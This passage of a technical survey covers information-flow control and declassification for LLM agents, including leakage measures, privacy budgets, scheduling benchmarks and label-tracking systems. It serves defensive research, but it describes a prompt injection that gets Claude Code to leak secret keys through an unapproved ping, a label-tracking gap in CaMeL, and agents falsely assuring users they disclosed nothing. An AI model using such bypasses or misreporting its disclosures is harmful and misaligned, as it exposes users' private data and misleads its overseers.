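Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge a pair of runs that together broke the researchers' rule. The models approved nearly every action when shown one at a time, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together. An agent's own account is also poor evidence. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5% of the sessions where an agent leaked a private fact, its final response assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

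Labels make a different error because they record where data might have gone. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES in 400 scenarios. FIDES raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treated a path from a data source to an outgoing call as strong evidence that data had traveled along it. It also missed 92 real flows, including some in which private data influenced an action without appearing in its text. The decision to block or allow an action therefore doesn't prove whether private data affected it.

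The remedy depends on the cause of the conflict. Changing the agent can fix an unnecessary leak, while more precise labels or less unnecessary reading can fix a false block. Asking Alex to approve a harmless refusal to Marco would also get the message sent, but Microsoft warns that relying on people to approve an agent's actions scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. If Alex wants Marco to know how the quarter went, neither better labels nor a more careful agent can remove the conflict, and someone with authority over the sales figures has to decide whether Marco may know.

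## How much private information must a task reveal?

If Alex decides that Marco may know whether sales beat the forecast, the agent can answer yes or no without sending the figures. The minimum release of a task is the least information about private data that an agent must make public to do the task correctly. Here it is just that answer, but for many tasks the minimum release is harder to determine.

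### Groups of indistinguishable states

Sabelfeld and Sands describe what an observer knows about a secret by grouping the possible values that the observer cannot tell apart, an approach they credit to Cohen. If the secret is a whole number, an observer who knows nothing about it has one group containing every number. An observer who knows only whether the number is even or odd has two groups. For an observer who knows the number, each possible number is in its own group. Such a division into groups is called a partition, and a finer partition means more knowledge.

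A partition can also serve as a limit on what a system releases. Write s(m) for what the observer sees when the secret is m. The system releases at most the parity of the secret if

**for all m and n: if m and n are both even or both odd, then s(m) = s(n).**

This is noninterference applied separately within each group. A system that publishes the last digit of the number breaks the limit, because 2 and 4 are both even but lead to different outputs. Strict noninterference is the special case with a single group. Pandey and colleagues' rule for their scheduling assistant is another case, since it groups all calendars with the same free slots.

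Sabelfeld and Sands write about programs, but their model extends to agent tasks. A partition of the possible states releases enough information for a task if, for each group, some public behavior is correct for every state in that group. It is a minimum release if no coarser partition would also be enough. The observer may then learn which group contains the true state, but nothing more about that state.

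In the eight-slot example, an outsider proposes slots 2, 5 and 7. Suppose the agent names the first of these that is free, or replies "none". An outsider who knows this rule can sort the 256 possible calendars into four groups:

| Reply | What the outsider learns | Calendars in the group |
|---|---|---|
| "2" | Slot 2 is free | 128 |
| "5" | Slot 2 is busy and slot 5 is free | 64 |
| "7" | Slots 2 and 5 are busy and slot 7 is free | 32 |
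| "none" | Slots 2, 5 and 7 are all busy | 32 |

The outsider learns nothing about the other five slots. No two groups can be merged, because no single reply would be correct for the whole merged group. But an agent that checked slot 5 first would produce a different partition that is just as coarse. A task can therefore have several minimum releases, and the user may have reasons to prefer one.

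The partition limits everything the observer can infer, including facts that no message states. *InferPriv* (2026) tested how much a curious recipient could infer about a user's sensitive attributes from indirect cues in an assistant's reply. It compared each case with a control in which the assistant's memory held no such attributes. Recipients could infer substantially more than the replies disclosed directly. Prompting the assistants to consider privacy reduced both direct disclosure and inference, but did not eliminate inference.

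### Counting bits

Partitions show what a release contains, but two partitions often can't be ranked by coarseness alone. Information theory gives each one a size. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the usual definition of leakage as the observer's uncertainty before seeing the output minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a deterministic program, *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) equates this with the entropy of the program's partition. If the groups have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the leakage is

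**−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).**

The four replies in the table have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so naming the first free slot reveals

**1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.**

Sending the whole free/busy pattern distinguishes all 256 calendars and reveals 8 bits. Noninterference corresponds to zero leakage (*Quantitative Information Flow*, 2010).

No other fixed rule for this task reveals less than 1.75 bits. Entropy is lowest when the groups are as unequal as possible. No reply is correct on more than 128 calendars, no two replies together cover more than 192, and "none" is the only correct reply on 32. The groups in the table reach all these limits, so they are as unequal as the task allows.

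A randomized agent can do better. If it picks at random among the proposed slots that are free, the reply "5" no longer proves that slot 2 is busy, and the average leakage falls to about 1.36 bits. This is the lowest average for any agent that is always correct. (Any other correct rule, averaged over all orderings of the three slots, turns into this one, and averaging cannot increase the leakage.)

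Shannon entropy can be a poor measure of how easily someone could guess a secret. Suppose one agent publishes the whole calendar when slot 1 is free and otherwise says only that slot 1 is busy, which leaks 4.5 bits. Another agent always publishes the first four slots, which leaks 4 bits. But an outsider could guess the full calendar correctly about 50% of the time with the first agent and 6% with the second.

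Smith (2011) surveys an alternative based on min-entropy, which measures how likely an adversary is to guess the secret in one try. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess increases. By this measure the two agents leak about 7 bits and 4 bits. In the meeting example, whether the agent follows a fixed order or picks at random, the chance of guessing the whole calendar rises from 1/256 to 4/256 on average, so the leakage is 2 bits.

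Two bits is also the least min-entropy leakage possible for that task. The earlier impossibility argument used four calendars with no correct reply in common. If there are k such calendars, all equally likely, an agent that is always correct must have a min-entropy leakage of at least log₂ k bits. The same k limits a noninterfering agent's worst-case success rate to at most 1/k.

The number of bits a task reveals depends on what the observer already believes. If published working hours make it 90% likely that slot 2 is free, then saying whether it is free reveals only 0.47 bits on average. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. Saying whether slot 5 is free reveals at most one bit, and so does saying whether a company is about to merge. Sabelfeld and Sands note that a policy can specify a partial release either by its content or purely by its quantity. A policy that only set a limit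 of one bit would not specify which bit the agent may reveal.

### Repeated requests

An outsider who asks about each of the eight slots separately receives one bit per answer. After eight questions the outsider has all eight bits, just as if the agent had sent the full pattern. Each answer looks harmless, and a check applied to only one message at a time would approve them all.

An outsider who receives two releases knows that the calendar lies in both of their groups, for example those with slot 2 free and those with slot 5 busy. Repeating a question reveals nothing new as long as the calendar and the rule stay the same, and overlapping questions reveal less together than the sum of what each reveals alone. But an organizer who rejects each slot the agent names and asks about the remaining ones eventually learns the status of slots 2, 5 and 7, so a task with a minimum release of 1.75 bits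 has revealed 3.

Sabelfeld and Sands give an example with credit cards. A policy allows a shop to reveal at most four digits of a card number for each purchase, but doesn't control which four. An attacker who asks for different digits each time can collect the entire number.

Random replies also lose their advantage if the agent chooses afresh each time it hears the same question, because the outsider eventually sees every free slot among the three and learns 3 bits. An agent that always names the first free slot still reveals only 1.75 bits. An agent could keep the advantage of random replies by making its random choice once and remembering it.

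*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar effect in methods that disguise a firm's prices and costs before they reach a language model. Sixty test firms each asked 16 questions that included the same product's price and cost. When the software drew a new secret key, mapping or noise value for each question, an attacker who could link the questions learned more as the number of questions grew.

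Outsiders can also adapt their questions to earlier answers, a case that *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* analyzes. Suppose an outsider knows that exactly one of the eight slots is free. Finding it can take seven questions if the outsider asks about one slot at a time, but it always takes three if the outsider asks whether it is among the first four and then keeps halving the remaining range. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much the answers reveal.

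But leakage can also happen early in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked when groups of agents first disclosed each protected value in conversations of increasing length. Total disclosure kept rising, but 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. The experiment counted only disclosed values, so it would not detect what an observer could infer by combining several harmless answers. Still, it suggests that a limit applied only late in a conversation would fail to prevent much of the leakage.

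### A budget for the whole task

In *OCELOT*, Xie and Li (2026) propose a privacy budget that covers everything an agent sends during a task. Their software sits between the agent and the outside world. For each outgoing message, a small language model marks the pieces that relate to a secret and proposes whether to leave each one unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or drop it.

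A conventional program then checks the markings, looks up the number of bits assigned to each piece and adds the total to a ledger. If the message would exceed the budget, the program tries a less revealing version. If no version fits the budget and still serves the task, it blocks the message or asks the user.

The leakage estimates come from experiments in which other language models try to guess the secret from the treated text. Each is a cautious upper estimate of how much the text improves their best guess, measured by min-entropy. The program multiplies each estimate by a factor based on how trusted the recipient is, for example 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for a recipient that may keep records and 4 for a hostile one. These multipliers are policy choices and don't change how much the recipient learns.

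In Xie and Li's illustration, a user asks an agent to book a flight, with a privacy budget of 4 bits. The flight search needs no personal data and uses none of the budget. The airline needs the passenger's name and date of birth, which count as 1.2 and 1.4 bits, so the booking uses 2.6 bits and goes through. The same details sent to a recipient with a multiplier of 2 would count as 5.2 bits and exceed the budget.

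The number of bits deducted depends on the type of data and how the software treats it, not on the actual value. If the ledger deducted 1 bit for the reply "2" and 3 bits for "none", when it ran out would depend on the calendar's contents, and an outsider could learn something about them from the agent's refusal to continue.

The system never exceeded its leakage budget in 22,585 runs because the program refuses any message that would take the total over the limit. The leakage estimates for each message still have to be tested against what an adversary can infer. Xie and Li did this with stronger models than those used to set the estimates. The estimates covered the measured leakage in 92.1% of cases, short of the 95% target, and an added safety margin raised this to 95.3%.

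The budget made the most difference on long tasks. Over as many as 50 steps, leakage under OCELOT leveled off near 1 bit, because the software sent each necessary detail once and repeating it revealed nothing new. With filters that judged each message separately, leakage grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24.

Budgeting accounted for only part of the improvement. When Xie and Li added a ledger to an existing leakage monitor that could only send or block a message, agents completed 78.4% of tasks on their main benchmark and leaked 1.42 bits on average. With the full system, agents completed 91.3% and leaked 0.31 bits. These leakage figures exclude data sent to services the task required, such as the airline, so they don't measure everything that left the user's control.

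The budget should also depend on the secret. A leak of 4 bits can raise an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by a factor of up to 16. If the secret is one of 256 equally likely calendars, the chance rises from 0.4% to as much as 6.25%. If it has 16 or fewer equally likely values, as a birth month does, 4 bits can reveal it completely.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) shows the same problem with a larger secret. Its software keeps a leakage ledger for an assistant that answers questions from private documents with help from a cloud model. The researchers planted a code with a million possible values and asked 48 questions designed to extract it. Without a leakage budget, the assistant revealed the code in 46 cases. With a budget of about 23 bits, it never did. But identifying one code in a million takes only about 20 bits, so the budget could not guarantee that the code would stay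 secret, even though it did in this test.

### What two private calendars must exchange

In the eight-slot example, the outsider's three proposed slots are public from the start. If two assistants instead have to find a common free slot in two private calendars, each must reveal something about its own user. Researchers have analyzed this task for decades in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together. *Communication and information complexity* (Braverman, 2022) describes a related field in which researchers try to minimize the information revealed.

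Brassard (2000), in *Quantum Communication Complexity*, presents the problem as two busy people looking for a day when both are free for lunch. He reports a 1987 proof by Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger that, in the worst case, the number of bits exchanged must grow in proportion to the number of days, even if the answer needs to be right only two times in three.

Whether two people have any free day in common is a simpler question. With n days, a deterministic method needs n + 1 bits of communication in the worst case. A randomized method with an error rate close to zero needs about 0.4827n bits, a constant that *From Information to Exact Communication* (Braverman, Garg and colleagues, 2012) determined exactly. *Practical Quantum Appointment Scheduling* (Touchette, Lovitz and Lütkenhaus, 2018) applies this result to arranging an appointment and concludes that any method using ordinary messages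 must leak at least 0.48n bits between the two parties. Quantum messages can leak less, although the equipment would be hard to build.

The messages can therefore reveal far more than the result. With 1,000 slots, there are only 1,001 possible outcomes, so the result reveals at most 10 bits, but in the hardest cases the messages needed to find it must reveal at least 480 bits. These bounds include everything a party with unlimited computing power could work out from the messages, so they do not rule out cryptographic methods that hide the intermediate steps from realistic computers.

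The hardest cases involve calendars with little or no overlap. Suppose instead that each slot in each calendar is independently free with probability 1/2, so both people are free in one slot out of four on average. If their assistants compare slots one at a time, they need about four comparisons on average to find a shared free slot. Each comparison reveals at most 2 bits, so the expected leakage is at most 8 bits however long the calendars are.

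Braverman and colleagues show that finding every common free day takes about 1.4923n bits in the hardest cases, roughly three times as many as finding out whether one exists. An assistant that needs a single meeting time should therefore not ask for a list of all the times that work.

### Privacy, success and fairness in CalBench

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured these trade-offs with software agents. In each of its 90 tasks, five agents with private 16-slot calendars arrange five meetings one after another, with three agents in each meeting. Errands fill 60% to 100% of the calendar slots, and the agents can move some errands for a penalty. The penalty is the same for all errands in half of the tasks and varies in the other half.

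The benchmark measures leakage by how far one agent's beliefs about another's calendar move. For each slot, the observer starts with a 50% belief that the other agent is available. The measure adds up the distances from 50% after the messages:

**leakage = |belief₁ − 0.5| + |belief₂ − 0.5| + … + |belief₁₆ − 0.5|.**

Learning one slot for certain adds 0.5 to the score, so a fully revealed calendar scores 8 for one observer in one meeting round. The score measures how much the observer's beliefs change and cannot be converted directly into bits.

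Zou and colleagues ran four fixed protocols as reference points. These use no language model and exchange only structured messages about slots. The results for tasks with uniform costs were:

| Protocol | What the agents exchange | Meetings scheduled | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, sent to one organizer | 100% | 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time, continuing until one works | 100% | 25.05 |
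| SD-MAP | "Possible" or "impossible" for one slot at a time | 62.2% | 0.12 |
| DSM-private | Scores for at most two slots at a time, stopping early | 45.8% | 0.00 |

The two protocols with low leakage left many meetings unscheduled. But higher leakage didn't guarantee a better result. DSM-welfare leaked about twice as much as IMAP but scheduled the same share of meetings and had almost the same excess cost.

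DSM-private does not satisfy noninterference, even though its measured leakage is 0.00. An agent using it scores impossible slots zero and other slots higher, so its messages change when its calendar changes. The 0.00 figure also seems to depend on how Zou and colleagues report their results, since they subtract an allowance of five slots' worth of leakage per agent in each game. A separate audit of DSM-private lists a raw total of 863.64 over 90 games. That is about 9.6 per game, or 1.9 per agent in each game, which is well within the allowance.

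The figures for language models are not comparable with those in the table. For the fixed protocols, the researchers calculated belief changes from the known meaning of each message. For the seven language models, they asked each agent after every round how its beliefs had changed, and counted only changes toward the truth. This method probably underestimates the leakage. When a separate model read the same messages, it found 4,490 slots' worth of leakage, compared with 1,752 from the agents' own reports in those games.

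Across all seven language models, agents that opened the discussion of a meeting leaked more private information (4.71 on average) than agents that spoke later (3.78). Their users' excess costs did not differ, so an assistant might protect its user's privacy somewhat by letting others propose times first.

Withholding information could also make the results less fair. Zou and colleagues measured unfairness by how far each agent's excess cost was from the group's average. In the tasks with varied costs, GPT-5.4 Mini had fairly low leakage (4.60) but the worst fairness score (1.376). It proposed times about as often as the other models and shared its availability at least as often. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others, so its partners had little basis for sharing the burden evenly.

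Low leakage did not always have this effect. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage (3.49) and the best fairness score (0.627). Zou and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in which information an agent withholds. The least that agents must reveal in a scheduling task therefore depends on what the users want. To find any common slot, the agents need to reveal only enough about availability to agree on one. If the users also want to share the inconvenience fairly, the agents have to reveal something about how inconvenient each slot would be.

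## Can such a task be completed without declassification?

In the eight-slot example, an assistant that always replies correctly reveals an average of at least 1.36 bits about its user's calendar, but noninterference allows it to reveal nothing. Several designs still seem to let an agent finish such a task without anyone deciding to release private data.

The same check works for all of them. It compares two low-equivalent situations, meaning they differ only in private information, where no public behavior is acceptable in both. If the outsider sees the same thing in both situations, the agent fails in at least one. If the outsider sees different things, private information has reached them, even if the labels don't show it.

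Suppose Marco asks Alex's agent whether quarterly sales beat the forecast, and Alex wants Marco to get a correct answer. The sales figures are in Priya's email, which only Alex and Priya may read. The correct answer is "yes" if those figures beat the forecast and "no" if they don't.

### Hiding the data from the planner

FIDES can store a tool result in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and a model that reads them obeys. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. The planner can't summarize emails it hasn't read, so it hands that job to a quarantined model, a separate language model that has no tools. The agent makes three calls:

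1. It reads the emails, and the software stores them as `#read_emails_0`.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarize `#read_emails_0`, and the software stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`.
3. It sends a Slack message with `#query_llm_0` as the text, and the software replaces that name with the summary.

The planner chose these calls without seeing the emails, so hostile instructions in them could not make it call a different tool. They could still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. The plan satisfies Costa and colleagues' rule for this example, that the model must base its tool calls on trusted inputs. But the rule does not address secrecy. The person on Slack reads a summary of the emails, and a correct summary changes when the emails do.

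Variables also keep their labels, and the summary's label is the join of the labels of all its inputs. Having a quarantined model write the summary doesn't change who may read it, so if one of the emails is Priya's and the recipient is Marco, FIDES's confidentiality policy blocks the message.

Hiding data removes some false blocks. As long as Priya's email stays in a variable, the planner's conversation doesn't take on the label {Alex, Priya}, and the agent can tell Marco that it can't discuss the figures before publication. But to tell him "yes" or "no", it has to send him something derived from the email.

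The published tests of FIDES mainly measure protection against hostile text. Without policy checks, attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic planner and never against one that kept tool results in variables. In these tests, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, so the results are not evidence that variables protect confidential data.

Isolation without exceptions also makes some tasks impossible. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that plans before it sees untrusted data but may endorse particular untrusted values, which means treating them as trusted. They ran it three times on each of 16 banking tasks. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 of 48 without it. The samples are small, but the reason for the difference is clear. Three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents,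 which is impossible if nothing in the file may influence a sensitive action. Marco's question has the same structure, but concerns secrecy instead of trust.

### Tracking labels more precisely

More precise labels can reduce the false blocks that label creep causes. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to drop the labels of documents that the model didn't need:

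1. Run the model on all the documents and record its output.
2. For each less restrictive label, keep only the documents that the label permits, and measure how well the model predicts the recorded output from those alone.
3. If the prediction is almost as good, run the model again on the smaller set and return the new output with the less restrictive label.

The second run makes the method safe because the software discards the original output and returns only text that the model wrote without the restricted documents. Their contents can't appear in that text, even if the test in step 2 gives the wrong result, whether by mistake or because of hostile text.

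This method would let the agent send Marco its refusal to discuss the figures, because the model can write the same refusal from Marco's email alone. It would not help the agent answer his question, because without Priya's email the model has no basis for choosing between "yes" and "no".

Siddiqui and colleagues measure prediction by perplexity, which for a one-word answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that word. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 with Priya's email and 1/2 without it, removing the email raises perplexity from 1 to 2. If the tolerance for this increase is below 1, the software keeps the restrictive label and blocks the answer. If the tolerance is 1 or more, the software drops the label and the model guesses the answer without the email.

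Their test data contain both kinds of case, although the labels record trust instead of secrecy. In 20 of 40 agent conversations, the agent could answer without the less trusted source, so a less restrictive label was possible. In the other 20, the agent needed that source, so no correct method could make the label less restrictive. Of 3,465 questions about news articles, only 647 allowed a less restrictive label.

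The method can also leak information through its decisions. The software has to use Priya's email to find out whether the agent can do without it. If Marco gets a reply only when the email is irrelevant, he learns something about the email from whether a reply arrives.

Other methods estimate influence directly. The one in *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numerical representation of each part of a prompt and measures how much the model's output distribution shifts. A large shift indicates a large flow, which may call for declassification. Someone still has to decide how small a flow the system may ignore, and a single word such as "yes" can matter a great deal. *Sightline* points out that any method that drops labels may miss a real flow, so nobody can rely on one without knowing how often it does. If the method misses a flow into the answer for Marco, he gets the answer only because of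 a tracking error.

### Rearranging the agents

A developer could give the private data to one agent and keep the others free of its label. Gregory and colleagues tested the limits of such arrangements by simulating label creep in more than 9,000 random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls. Labels cannot be removed in the simulation, so an agent that picks up a high-sensitivity label keeps it for the rest of the task. The agent also passes the label on whenever it sends its results to another agent.

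Utility loss, measured by the share of calls that the label affected, was generally lower in denser networks, which have a larger share of the possible direct links between agents. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser layout always had a lower loss. In a sparse network, results travel through intermediate agents, which pick up labels from data they don't need. The loss therefore also rose with the average number of links separating two agents, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

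Assigning sensitive tools to dedicated agents also helped. For example, one agent might handle all access to bank data. But a denser network has more links to monitor, and their number can grow with the square of the number of agents.

Even in the baseline layout, labels spread to every agent that uses a sensitive result. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better layouts must be combined with declassification.

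For example, suppose one agent reads Priya's email and another writes to Marco. If the first agent passes on the answer to Marco's question, the label goes with it, and the second agent isn't allowed to send the message. If the first agent passes on nothing, the second has to guess the answer, like the second process in Finkbeiner and colleagues' proof.

Dividing the work among agents also creates new places for leaks. Xu and colleagues found that redaction and access control could preserve a task's results but still allow substantial inferences about private data from the messages between agents. They propose limiting each message to what the next step requires, which they describe as a form of declassification.

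### Weakening the rule to explicit secrecy

Another approach is to change the rule instead of the agent. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, proposed as a definition of what taint tracking protects. Taint tracking follows marked data as a program copies it from place to place. Many tools used it before anyone had worked out exactly what security it provides.

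To apply the definition, take one run of a program and list the steps it carried out, leaving out the tests that decided between them. The result is a program without branches. Write g for its effect on the data. A run that starts from d₁ satisfies explicit secrecy if

**for all d₂: if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).**

The same g appears on both sides, even though a run from d₂ might have taken different steps. Noninterference compares what the program actually does from each starting point, so it also takes differences in the steps into account.

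*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) uses a short program to show the gap between the two rules. Here h is a private value that is either true or false:

```
l = 0
if h: l = 1
output(l)
```

If h is true, the program sets l to 0, then to 1, and outputs it. Those steps would output 1 whatever h is. If h is false, the program sets l to 0 and outputs it, and those steps would output 0 whatever h is. Both runs therefore satisfy explicit secrecy, yet the output reveals h completely.

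The same study describes a stricter rule called observable secrecy, which keeps the test of h but empties the branch that the program didn't take. This rule detects the leak only when h is true.

Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive and chose explicit secrecy as a compromise between security and usefulness. They point to systems that already use explicit secrecy to stop data theft, including web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones.

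Under explicit secrecy, an observer can still learn private information from which steps the agent takes. For example, the rule permits both the fixed reply to recruiters and the choice between separate "accept" and "decline" tools.

The definition of explicit secrecy sets no limit on what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls, although Costa and colleagues describe it as limited. For example, a program could send the fixed word "free" or "busy" for each slot in an eight-slot calendar. Every run would satisfy explicit secrecy, and the recipient would learn all 8 bits. Garby and colleagues similarly criticize the rule because leaks through a program's decisions can be efficient.

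The label checks in FIDES can be stricter than the guarantee. Once the planner has read the calendar into its conversation, everything it writes, even the word "free", carries the calendar's label. The confidentiality policy would then block those eight messages to an uncleared recipient. An observer may still learn something from the order of other calls or from the absence of a call.

A system can instead track decisions as well as data, as *SPA* does, and refuse any call whose combined label doesn't satisfy the tool's policy. This would stop the reply to the recruiter from leaking the user's plans but would also leave the task undone.

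Tracking decisions is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. CaMeL stops a program if its decision to email an outsider depends directly on whether an account balance exceeds some threshold. But the program can first set a variable called `rich` to true, and then set it to false if the balance does not exceed the threshold. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as private. The program can then email the outsider if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

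### Adding a reader to the label

The agent could answer Marco if someone added him to the readers of Priya's email. The labels would then be the same as if Priya had copied him in, and the message would pass the check. Sending it would also satisfy noninterference, because situations that differ in Priya's email would no longer be low-equivalent for Marco.

Sometimes such a change only corrects a mistaken label. A system may infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but Costa and colleagues note that someone may have shared the email more widely. If Marco already had permission to read the figures, the old label was wrong and adding him to it releases nothing new.

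If Marco did not already have permission, adding him to the email's list of readers is itself declassification. It also releases more than the task requires, because Marco asked a yes-or-no question, but the new label allows the agent to send him the figures and everything else in the email, now or later. Anyone who can edit the list of readers can therefore declassify. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, the register of trusted recipients belongs to the host system, not the agent.

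### Encrypting the inputs

Encryption can hide a reply from people without the key on its way to a meeting organizer, but the organizer has to read the reply for the task to succeed. Since the organizer is the outsider in this case, encryption doesn't remove the conflict.

Secure multi-party computation lets people compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three employees earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 and want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, using arithmetic that wraps around at some large number. They keep one and give one to each colleague. Each person then adds the three numbers they hold and announces the total. The three totals sum to 150,000, so the average is 50,000. If everyone follows the procedure, the numbers they exchange reveal nothing beyond this result.

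The result still depends on private data, so publishing it violates noninterference just as it did when a statistician computed it. The usual definition of security for these methods compares them with a trusted go-between who collects the inputs and returns only the agreed result. This definition allows participants to learn anything they can work out from that result and their own input. For instance, the employee who earns 40,000 can work out that the other two earn 110,000 between them.

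Two assistants could use the same kind of method to find a shared free slot. Neither would see the other's full calendar, and realistic computers could not extract the hundreds of bits that ordinary messages must reveal in the hardest cases. But the organizer would still learn that the user is free in the chosen slot. A dishonest organizer could also find out whether the user is free in any particular slot by entering a calendar with only that slot free. Cryptography can reduce what is released to close to the minimum the task requires, but someone still has to decide that the organizer may have the result.

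### Having the user send the message

An agent can draft a reply and leave the user, Alex, to send it. If only Alex sees the draft, the agent satisfies noninterference. But when Alex sends it, Marco receives an answer that depends on Priya's email, so Alex, rather than the agent, has declassified the information.

Alex may not have the authority to do so. The label on Priya's email allows Alex to read the figures, but not necessarily to pass them on. Alex may also be unable to tell what the draft reveals. If it proposes slot 11, Alex can't tell from the text whether the agent avoided slot 10 because of a confidential interview. Approving many such drafts is also a burden.

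This approach protects private data only if every route out of the system goes through the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether a server is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. When the computer looked up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

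A looser version treats the user's original request as permission. Costa and colleagues consider a system that checks whether a tool call arose from trusted inputs but skips the confidentiality check. Such a system can send private data to people not cleared to see it, but only if no untrusted text has influenced the call. This assumes that the user intended the release. Costa and colleagues call this a form of robust declassification, which aims to prevent attackers from controlling what a system releases. The assumption can fail even without an attacker, because models sometimes misread a request or make unnecessary calls.

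### Is this only a matter of definition?

A critic could object that this conclusion is true by definition. If declassification means any authorized flow of private information to an uncleared person, then every approved method of completing the task involves declassification. The critic could also change the policy so that the term no longer applies. If a company adopts a rule like Pandey and colleagues', which lets people who invite its employees to meetings know which of the employees' slots are free, an assistant can propose a free slot without declassifying anything.

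The critic is right that the change need not be called declassification, since the impossibility proof shows only that what the outsider sees must change with the private data. But the company has still decided to let outsiders learn something about its employees' calendars, even though it decided this once, in a policy, instead of separately for each message. The practical difference is whether someone can find and review that decision or the information gets out without any record of one.

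Suppose Marco learns that sales beat the forecast, and Priya asks how Marco found out. If the label tracker missed the flow, the log shows an ordinary message that passed every check. The log may look the same if the system allows implicit flows. Garby and colleagues make this criticism of FIDES. When a system relaxes its guarantee silently, a person reviewing a run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

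An explicit release gives Priya more information. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a model may propose a release, but only trusted code can issue one. The release records the type of information it contains, its sources, where it may go, and which pieces of code issued and checked it.

*Agent libOS* describes a release that works only once and only for a particular sender, destination, message, and specific versions of the sources and the policy. An agent allowed to send Marco "yes" could not use that release to send him the figures or to tell someone else. The release would also stop applying if Priya corrected the figures before the agent sent the message.

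Explicit exceptions, unlike missed flows, also make it possible to prove what remains protected. Garby and colleagues keep trust and secrecy separate in their language and prove that an endorsement, which relaxes the rule for trust, leaves the secrecy guarantee intact.

In tests by Garby and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against Randori, both times on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. In both runs the agent had endorsed the file, so the researchers could trace the failure to that recorded decision, and the attack failed when they removed endorsement. But they acknowledge that nothing in their language stops a careless planner from endorsing too much.

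## What must an explicit declassification specify?

If Priya asks how Marco learned about the quarterly sales, a recorded permission helps only if it is specific. "Marco may know about sales" would cover a yes-or-no answer, the figures themselves, and next quarter's figures. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted proposed definitions of safe release along four dimensions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

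### Four entries for one reply

In the eight-slot example, an organizer proposes slots 2, 5 and 7, and an agent answers from its user's private calendar. A policy for that reply could have these entries:

| Dimension | Entry for the reply |
|---|---|
| What | The first free slot among those proposed, or "none" if all are busy |
| Who | The user permits the release; the organizer may choose which slots to ask about, but controls nothing else |
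| Where | Only the function that answers meeting requests may release the slot, and only to the organizer's address |
| When | After the user has agreed to meet this organizer, and once per request |

The "where" entry names both a piece of code and a destination because Sabelfeld and Sands count both as locations. They also include under "when" limits on how quickly or how often a secret leaks, such as a guarantee that nobody can extract a password in a realistic amount of time. They leave out "why" because the reasons for a release are part of designing a system, which comes before writing code.

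In *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg combine the dimensions in a policy for a clinic. A bookkeeper may send an insurance representative a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The record must be the latest version and reflect a firm diagnosis, the software must first log the transfer, and both people must have valid credentials for their roles. The policy attaches these conditions to the single line of code that copies the diagnosis, and a program checker verifies that they hold whenever that line runs.

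### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give an exact form to the "what" entry. The policy lists expressions e₁, …, eₙ whose values the program may reveal, which they call escape hatches. A program satisfies delimited release if

**for all d₁ and d₂: if d₁ ≈ d₂ and eᵢ(d₁) = eᵢ(d₂) for every i, then Pub(d₁) = Pub(d₂).**

If two situations agree on public data and on every listed expression, the observer must see the same thing in both. This is ordinary noninterference when the list is empty. Otherwise, the values of the listed expressions divide the situations into groups, and noninterference must hold within each group.

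For the meeting reply, the list has one entry:

**e = the first free slot among the proposed slots, or "none".**

An expression may combine private and public data, as e does with the calendar and the organizer's proposal. A tester can check an agent against the policy by looking for two calendars that give e the same value but lead to different replies.

| What the agent does | Permitted? | Reason |
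|---|---|---|
| Names the first free proposed slot, or says "none" | Yes | The reply is e itself |
| Says only whether any proposed slot works | Yes | The reply can be worked out from e |
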